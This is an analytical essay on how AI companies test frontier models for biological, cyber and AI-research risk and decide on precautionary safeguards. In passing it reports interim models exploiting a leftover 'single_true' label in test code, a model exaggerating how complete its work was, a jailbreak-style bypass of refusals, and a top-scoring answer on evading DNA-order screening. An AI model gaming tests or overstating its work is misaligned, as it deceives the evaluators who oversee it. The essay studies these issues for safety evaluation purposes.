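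When a test is saturated, a pass still counts, but the test can't show how far above the threshold a model is or whether the next model is more dangerous.

Astra's failure on ProtocolQA is harder to interpret. ProtocolQA uses well-known, published procedures, while those in TroubleshootingBench are not online, so a model that relied on memory should have done better on ProtocolQA, but Astra did worse. This gives some reassurance that its other scores did not come from memorised answers, but it also suggests that tests of apparently similar skills may measure different things.

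### Astra and the Critical tier in biology

For the Critical tier, which concerns new threats and fully automated production, OpenAI believes the bottlenecks include creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. Its four current tests all concern design, and use harmless or indirect stand-ins for the dangerous task:

- **AAV capsid packaging.** The model studies 5,000 variants of the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, then predicts how well another 1,100 will assemble.
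- **SHP2 protein function.** The model sees laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a human protein, and predicts the rest.
- **Coronavirus cell entry.** The model predicts the results of an academic experiment on how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through a protein found in 35 mammals. The experimenters used versions of the viruses that could not reproduce.
- **Phage–plasmid evolution.** The model predicts which mutations will appear next as a virus that infects bacteria evolves over 30 days.

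OpenAI ran three of the tests on a "helpful-only" version of Astra as well, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

| Test | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| SHP2 protein function | Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
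| Phage–plasmid evolution | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra crossed none of the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. On two of the tests, capsid packaging and cell entry, Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529 on the first and 0.43 on the second.

These thresholds are based on weaker evidence than those for the High tier. OpenAI relied mainly on internal discussion and expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside experts for the three newest tests, rather than measuring how well experts perform. It calls the thresholds preliminary and admits they are hard to set. For example, nobody knows whether a model that explained 60 percent of the variation in one human protein would help much in designing a pathogen.

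The four tests also leave out much of what OpenAI thinks an attacker would need. The company refined its list of bottlenecks at a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. Besides design, the list includes creative ideas, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. If every item is necessary, failing at design is enough to rule the model out. But an expert who already had a design, or could get one elsewhere, might need the model only for the other steps.

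OpenAI also reported results from two older Critical-tier tests for the last time. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored zero, against a threshold of 30 percent. Each set of five had exactly one correct answer, so picking one candidate at random would have succeeded 20 percent of the time, and the zero probably reflects something other than knowledge of biology. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label containing "single_true" that was left in the test software.

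In the other retired test, models had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to particular proteins. Astra's designs beat those of a free design program 11.27 percent of the time, well short of the 90 percent threshold. Other AI models scored the designs, with no laboratory check. A stronger model might raise its score by copying the scoring models' mistakes, and OpenAI would have trouble telling this from real progress.

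SecureBio's results were mixed. Astra scored 57.8 percent on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen and close to OpenAI's own figure. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens, but was considerably better at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83 percent of the published performance against Sol's 69 percent. SecureBio also recorded the first response to earn full marks on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After examining the answer, its experts questioned whether it would work in practice, which the automatic score could not show.

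### What studies with people add

Question sets measure what a model knows, but the High tier depends on what a novice could do with that knowledge. The novice has to ask the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the work by hand. An uplift study tests this more directly by comparing people who have the model with a control group that doesn't.

OpenAI has run such studies in "wet labs", where people handle real biological materials, and says that further ones could change its conclusion that Astra belongs in the High tier. They could only lower Astra's tier, since the model is already High and these studies concern novices. A company might therefore have both a commercial and a scientific reason to pay for them.

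Anthropic used several kinds of human study for Mythos 5.1. In one, it asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then rate its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

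These sessions revealed a weakness that a question set would probably have missed. The model gave optimistic plans and assured users that practical obstacles were not a problem, but readily revised the plans when someone objected. Users who knew too little to object carried forward mistakes that more knowledgeable users caught, so a novice would get less from the model than its test scores suggest.

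In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours and the model's help to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise.

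That result is some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't replace scarce specialists. But five teams is a very small sample, and plant pathologists are not the world-leading weapons experts that Anthropic's threshold refers to. The exercise also had no group working without the model, so it couldn't test the view of seven of the nine participants that the task would have been impossible without it.

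Anthropic repeated the approach for Mythos 5.2 in November, with different scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's system card, says graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the model is below Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold but complains that the company has not said what result would put it above. He also doubts that this method will identify a dangerous model in advance.

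### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic gives less weight to automated biology tests than OpenAI does. It sets "benchmarks of notable capability", which resemble indicative thresholds, but a model can exceed them without reaching the tier. In tests for Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, Mythos 5.1 exceeded the benchmarks on two long virology tasks and on a version of SecureBio's virology test, but not on a test of evading DNA screening. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached the threshold, and treated the model as if it had.

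For the novel-weapons threshold, Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark on both automated tests. In one, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and design better ones. On average, it performed above the 75th percentile of 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, because the company regards these skills as necessary but not sufficient. It relied on the experts' findings that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and sometimes misrepresented earlier research.

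The other test was a version of the capsid-packaging task that OpenAI uses. To meet Anthropic's benchmark, a model must use reasoning alone to do better than a simple application of ESM-2, a freely available protein model. On OpenAI's version, ESM-2 scores 0.288 and the threshold is 0.600. Astra would have passed easily if OpenAI, like Anthropic, had set the bar at ESM-2's performance. The two versions give the model different data and use different measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But because Anthropic's bar is low, its test serves as an early warning that experts can overrule. With its higher bar, OpenAI treats a failure as part of the case for ruling the tier out.

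Anthropic's approach depends heavily on the quality of its expert studies, but most participants used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that this version was weaker in some of the ways that counted against the model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. It applied the same conclusion to its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, in that model's *System Card* (2026), because the results differed only modestly and several of the disqualifying weaknesses remained.

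Google DeepMind separates early warnings from final judgements more clearly. It sets an "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests below the CCL. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary from a service that tracks company documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL. After its early-warning tests, Google DeepMind assesses the model's capabilities more broadly and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable.

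### Judging AI research from the inside

For automated AI research, Anthropic has largely stopped using tests with fixed tasks. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of them, so the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied most on the experience of its staff, who had used the model extensively before release and did not think it was close to replacing them. The model stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and sometimes ignored important instructions.

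Anthropic also has an internal test called CoBench, in which a model receives the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

Staff can also estimate how much a model speeds them up. In April 2026, Anthropic asked its technical staff to compare their productivity using Claude Mythos Preview with their productivity without AI. On average, they said they were about four times as productive with the model, yet Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. Anthropic distinguishes the two measures, and both estimates could be right, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release,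 suspected that the staff had overestimated their productivity gain.

METR's own test lasted ten working days and covered three sets of tasks. It also drew on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR found the model especially strong where feedback was clear and plentiful, but below expert level in research judgement, and thought it probably could not automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic called this consistent with its own assessment. But METR had not set out to check whether the model met Anthropic's threshold, and much of its evidence came from Anthropic.

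In a longer investigation, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

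Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration of progress, and its estimate is close enough to this that small differences matter. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

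In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

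Days later, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. METR's range is wide enough to support either side. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the judgement depends largely on which answer the company defaults to when unsure.

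## What happens when a tier cannot be ruled out

A company that tests a model against a threshold can reach three verdicts. It can rule the tier out if it has enough evidence that the model has not reached the threshold, or confirm the tier if it has good evidence that the model has reached it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company can say only that it has not ruled the tier out.

When a company cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, it still has to decide whether to add safeguards. If it waits for confirmation, it may be selling a dangerous model without them. If it adds them at once, it may spend money and turn away customers because of a danger that doesn't exist. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly acted without waiting and treated the model as if it had reached the tier, which is called a precautionary classification.

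### Why tests so often leave the question open

Part of the problem is that a small number of failed attempts can't rule out a low success rate. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a well-defended system 20 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, which is about 5 percent when p is 14 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 14 percent.

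An attacker might be content with much less. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all 20 trials in more than a third of such tests (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), yet someone who could run it 100 times would almost certainly get in at least once. More trials help, but slowly:

| Trials without a success | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
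| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A company can afford 300 automated runs of a hacking task. It can't easily put 300 novices in a laboratory for several months.

The calculation also relies on favorable assumptions. It assumes that the trials are independent, but 20 attempts on the same target with the same tools may all fail for the same reason. It also assumes that the task resembles a real attack and that the testers have gotten the model to perform at its best. If either of these last two assumptions is wrong, extra trials won't help.

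Confirming a tier is also difficult, more so in biology than in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a working exploit against real, well-defended software is hard to dispute, even if people disagree about how many a model must produce. The equivalent in biology would be a novice making a weapon with the model's help, and nobody can run that test. A company can therefore go years without confirming or ruling out a biological tier.

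Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick, easy biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

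Other companies have the same difficulty. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study of eight companies by the research institute Epoch AI, found that the most common biological tests were publicly described benchmarks. Models quickly reach top scores on these, and it is uncertain what a high score implies about the risk of an attack.

### What each company does by default

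Anthropic once had an explicit rule for this situation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model could keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the company showed that it was "sufficiently far below" every threshold. To do so, Anthropic had to:

- identify the likeliest and most harmful ways someone could misuse the model, and make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any that carried substantial risk
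- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- test a version without safety training, using the tools, prompts and further training that a realistic attacker could afford
- forecast, at least informally, how much the results would improve before the next round of tests.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant adopting the ASL-3 safeguards and carrying out a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

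The phrase "sufficiently far" required a margin below the threshold. A model that tested below the threshold could still fail to qualify, because over the following months someone might find a better way to use it, or steal the weights and train it further. If a model was only just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also restrict further training until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. According to a footnote, this uncertainty could last for "a substantial period", even for models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

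Anthropic's practice has been less uniform since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the known-weapons threshold, though it was not fully sure that the model had. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the same model was below the novel-weapons threshold, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to consider whether such an uncertain judgement met the requirement for strong evidence.

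OpenAI shows how confident it is in a classification mostly through its choice of verb. It "treats" a model as High when it is being cautious, and says that a model "meets" the threshold when it is confident. This makes little difference to users, because the model gets High safeguards either way.

Google DeepMind instead builds caution into its tests by setting an alert threshold below the Critical Capability Level (CCL). The gap between them is a safety margin, ideally wide enough that a model could not cross the whole gap between one round of testing and the next. Nobody knows how wide that is, which is why Anthropic dropped its own fixed buffer.

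An alert doesn't automatically trigger safeguards, as the case of Gemini 3.1 Pro showed. If a fuller assessment is also inconclusive, Google has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For its tracked level on evading human oversight, however, doubt alone is enough.

### The cases from 2025 and early 2026

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people plan to acquire biological weapons, complete long virology tasks and evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It also asked experts to probe the model. Anthropic said the results had improved so much that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. The company released it with ASL-3 safeguards and called this a "precautionary and provisional" step.

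Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that shared a system card with Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2. A precautionary classification depends partly on the strength of the evidence, so two closely related models can be classified differently. Anthropic could make a convincing case that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold but could no longer make one for Opus 4, though it did not claim that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

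In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. The company's explanation, preserved by ConductAtlas, was that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. The classification triggered the safeguards against misuse and theft that OpenAI requires at High. The next month, OpenAI classified the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same way.

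In December 2025, OpenAI said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. It adopted this precaution before it had a particular model to classify. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find, rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue.

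In that announcement, OpenAI described a High model as one that could develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first of these capabilities is close to the Critical definition, so High sounds more demanding in the announcement than in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI planned to train models to refuse clearly abusive requests, and to monitor its products for suspicious activity. If it found any, it might block the answer, send the request to a less capable model or act against the account. It also hired outside teams to try to break through its combined defences, and promised a "trusted access" programme in which vetted security workers could use more of a model's abilities.

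**The first High cyber model (February 2026).** OpenAI later said the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity dated from February 2026, but did not name it. It was almost certainly GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from that month. According to the website AI Productivity, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.4, the successor to GPT-5.3 Codex, extend those OpenAI developed for the earlier model. The site also describes GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

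### What became of these classifications

None of the four classifications was dropped. OpenAI's cyber classification was the first to be replaced by one based on firmer evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" its three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. By September, it had confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so Astra had clearly passed the High threshold too.

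The precautionary classifications in biology lasted longer. OpenAI still described Astra's High rating in biology as a precaution in September 2026, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. In November, it changed its wording for the next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it had "determined" that both new models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry.

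The change does not seem to reflect a sudden increase in ability. Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes since earlier models and no distinct step up. OpenAI may have decided that the evidence it had built up over a year was enough. Or it may not have meant much by the new wording, since one sentence covers both biology and cybersecurity, and the evidence for cybersecurity is much stronger.

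Anthropic's classification has also become firmer. The summary of its system card for Mythos 5.1 states outright that the model has the capabilities described in the known-weapons threshold, although the detailed assessment was less certain. By then, sixteen months after Opus 4, the safeguards were well established, but the finding they were based on was still partly precautionary.

### When precaution is worth the cost

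The argument for acting on incomplete evidence compares two costs. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, H the expected harm if it does and the company adds no safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards, including any useful work they prevent. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, the company should add them when:

p × H > C

For example, suppose an attack would do $200 billion of damage, which is within the range that OpenAI counts as severe harm, and a capable, unprotected model would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an attack while it was on the market. H is then $200 million. If the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model has the capability, the expected harm is $40 million. The company should therefore add safeguards that cost $30 million, even though it thinks the model probably lacks the capability.

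The break-even point is C divided by H, which is 15 percent in this example. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Benefit of safeguards | Cost | Add them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Only a 5% chance of the capability | $10 million | $30 million | No |
| Safeguards stop only half of the harm | $20 million | $30 million | No |
| Attack ten times as likely, 5% chance of the capability | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |

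These numbers are invented, except for the size of the disaster, and real ones would be hard to find. Nobody can reliably say whether a model adds one chance in a thousand of an attack or one in a million. The 14 percent calculated earlier can't stand in for p, because it is an upper limit on how often a model succeeds at a task, while p is the chance that the model has crossed a threshold. The formula is mainly useful for showing that "it probably hasn't reached the tier" is a poor reason to leave a model unprotected when the possible harm is very large.

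It also shows why setting a rule in advance helps. Because most of H would fall on the public while the company bears much of C, a company that counted only its own losses would wait for far more evidence than it should. A rule like the one in version 2.2 makes it harder to do that quietly.

Precaution has been fairly affordable so far. Anthropic says it was able to adopt the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not be true at higher levels. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". If no adequate safeguards exist, the cautious choice is to withhold the model, and C becomes everything people would have gained from using it. Companies will probably want stronger evidence before withholding a model, although OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra when it only suspected that the model was Critical.

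### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that a provisional classification can last indefinitely. Once the company has added the safeguards, it can sell the model, and nothing forces it to determine whether the model actually reached the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to review and reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year to check that they were still suitable, but it did not require the company to resolve its doubts about the model.

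A company's own customers are equally well protected whether the classification is provisional or confirmed. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act. It now concedes that its own uncertainty makes for "a weak external case". A government is unlikely to impose costly rules on a whole industry because one company couldn't rule out that its model had reached a threshold.

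Precaution also blocks legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The burden is uneven, though, and a virologist or a security engineer may run into them every day.

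The safeguards can also reduce performance for people who work on neither subject. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference between their scores is a rough measure of the safeguards' effect on performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the release, reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Cyber safeguards caused the loss, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

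Companies have several ways to limit how much these safeguards interfere with legitimate use. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer. Vetted users can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Better classifiers also help, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. But Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, so improvements in capability can offset some of the gains from better classifiers.

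Confirmed classifications can impose these burdens too. OpenAI had already confirmed Astra's cyber tier when it said it expected the model's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". But when Astra turns away a security engineer, it is guarding against an ability that OpenAI has demonstrated, whereas the safeguards that led ChatGPT agent to turn away a biologist in 2025 may have been guarding against an ability the model did not have.

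Applying a tier's safeguards as a precaution may weaken a company's incentive to find out whether the model belongs in that tier. Suppose a company already treats a model as High and pays for a large study with novices. If the study confirms the tier, the company's obligations stay the same. If the study rules the tier out, the company can relax its safeguards, but it may have replaced the model by then. A company would have a much stronger reason to pay for good evidence if it had to either prove its model safe or withhold it.

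Anthropic's laboratory trial is some evidence against this, since the company supported the trial after it had already adopted the safeguards. The company mainly complained that the research was slow. Companies also still have to rule out the next tier, where the safeguards are more expensive and the stakes are higher, and some of the same studies are useful for both tiers. That keeps up the pressure to test, but the tests will mostly concern experts and new weapons. How much a model helps a novice could remain unresolved indefinitely.

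A deadline would address much of this. When a company makes a precautionary classification, it could say what evidence would settle the matter and when it expects to have that evidence. If the date passed without an answer, the company would have to explain why. The safeguards could stay on throughout, so the public would lose no protection.

### Where the newest models stand

The table below gives the ratings of the leading models from the three companies as of early December 2026. Several entries need explanation.

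The known-weapons entry for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is Anthropic's rating of the previous version, 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, still has strong biology safeguards. It also has strong cybersecurity safeguards, although Anthropic has no cyber threshold and does not classify the model in that area.

The Google DeepMind entries are for Gemini 4 Argon, from October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and the model would have to show such acceleration to reach the lower research threshold. Google also tests the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, but not against manipulation. That choice would make sense if Google considered the model to be at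 or near the cyber and CBRN thresholds, so the table marks both as probably precautionary. On 28 October, Google announced a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest model, with leading cybersecurity abilities. Argon's ratings may not hold for Carbon.

"Ruled out" means the company has judged the model to be below the threshold, and outsiders may disagree. Mowshowitz, for example, rejects Anthropic's conclusion on automated research.

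| Model | Domain | Tier or threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | High | Confirmed, after more than a year of precautionary ratings for earlier models |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Confirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Confirmed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Known chemical and biological weapons | Known-weapons threshold | Precautionary, based on version 5.1 |
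| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Novel-weapons threshold | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated AI research | Replaces research staff or doubles the rate of progress | Ruled out, but disputed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Cybersecurity | No threshold | Safeguards without a classification |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | CBRN weapons | Uplift level 1 | Probably precautionary |
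| Gemini 4 Argon | Cybersecurity | Uplift level 1 | Probably precautionary |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AI research | Acceleration level 1 | Ruled out |

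## What a tier requires before public release

A company may release a model that has reached a tier such as High if it can show that its safeguards make severe misuse unlikely enough. The frameworks are much more specific about who judges this than about how unlikely misuse must be.

### OpenAI's release review

OpenAI reviews any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the risk. This exception saves a lot of work. For example, when OpenAI released two smaller models in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity and used the safeguards it had already built for the GPT-5.6 models.

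The review starts with the Capabilities Report on the model's test results. If the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends safeguards and an assessment of how well they work. OpenAI says it will start building the safeguards earlier, as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

A second document, the Safeguards Report, deals with the protections. Staff list the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one they choose safeguards, a method of measuring how well these work, and a minimum result, which OpenAI calls an "efficacy threshold". The report contains:

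- each route to harm, matched with the safeguards and security controls meant to block it
- evidence of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the risk that remains
- any notable limitations in this information.

OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests with the protections switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a model that refuses a plain question will do badly on the test and so appear safe, but may still give the answer to a user with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

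The SAG then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

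The group only advises. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a launch by delaying. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a launch, so this check depends on the committee reviewing decisions closely and in time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses doubt that the group, the committee or the board would successfully oppose what leadership wanted.

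### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask for

Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard was more detailed about what the company had to show. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria before releasing a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards:

1. Threat modelling: make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways an attacker could catastrophically misuse the system.
2. Defence in depth: build several layers, each meant to catch what the others miss.
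3. Red-teaming: show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools.
4. Rapid remediation: show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they made a meaningful difference to an attacker.
5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still within the accepted range.
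6. Trusted users: set rules for giving vetted people a version with fewer safeguards, and show that other controls made up for the difference.
7. Third-party environments: document how the model would meet the same criteria when a partner, such as a cloud company, hosts it.

The word "consistently" in the red-teaming criterion means that a model can pass despite an occasional harmful answer. Anthropic also warned that a model might be unable to pass if the company published its weights or let untrusted users train it further without moderation, since either would make the safeguards easy to remove. A developer of open models that followed this standard might have to withhold the weights of any model above the threshold.

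Anthropic staff wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that the company had met the standard, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether they agreed. Before going ahead, they shared the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. The policy required them to share the decision but not to get either body's consent.

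Google DeepMind bases its review on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the September 2025 revision of its framework, when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, staff develop safeguards and the safety case together, testing and improving the safeguards and revising the case as they go. The case covers how likely misuse is and how severe the consequences would be. The company releases the model externally only after the appropriate governance body has judged the case adequate, and it keeps updating the case after launch.

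Google DeepMind's case is similar in substance to OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which must also match each danger to a defence and support each defence with evidence. Both companies leave the standard open-ended, with Google DeepMind requiring an "adequate" case and OpenAI requiring sufficient safeguards.

### The layers that guard against biological misuse

OpenAI published a summary of its Safeguards Report for Astra. The biological section covers the High tier and explains in unusual detail how the layers of safeguards work together.

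The attacker is a novice trying to make a known pathogen. OpenAI assumes that this person would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, because laboratory work keeps going wrong in ways that a single answer can't cover. It therefore worries more about a steady supply of harmful answers than about one getting through. It tests the defences against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. OpenAI keeps these scenarios confidential, except from a few outside experts.

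Training the model to refuse blocks direct requests for harmful help. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse requests for help with making weapons, and with laboratory work that has peaceful uses but would be valuable to an attacker. In high-risk situations, the company can switch Astra to a stricter setting in which it refuses more of these dual-use requests. The main weakness of refusals is that a clever prompt can bypass them.

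Classifiers are meant to catch what a jailbroken model writes. A fast program first checks whether a conversation touches on dangerous biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges where the answer falls on a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. If the system detects signs in them that harmful text is coming, it pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue.

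OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make it less likely that the same trick beats both. Suppose refusals miss 1 harmful request in 50 and classifiers miss 1 in 20. If the misses are unrelated, only 1 request in 1,000 gets past both. If the same prompts fool both layers, as many as 1 in 50 could get through, in which case the classifiers add nothing.

Account enforcement targets repeated attempts at misuse. When an account triggers enough warnings, an automated system examines it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI can then monitor the account more heavily, block more of its requests, cut off its access to the most sensitive capabilities, or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without shutting down the whole product. Someone who is banned may open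 another account, so OpenAI suggests testing how many accounts a red team can create without detection.

Vetted access is meant to reduce the harm these restrictions do to legitimate research. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme gives approved organisations help with sensitive work that the public version refuses. OpenAI checks each institution and its intended use, then continues to monitor these users and block the most dangerous requests.

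In the equivalent programme for cybersecurity, much can depend on the vetting. OpenAI found that on a test of writing working demonstrations of software flaws, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent in a configuration for approved defenders. For that kind of work, vetting replaces most of the protection that refusals and classifiers give. An attacker who steals an approved user's account gets the same access, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

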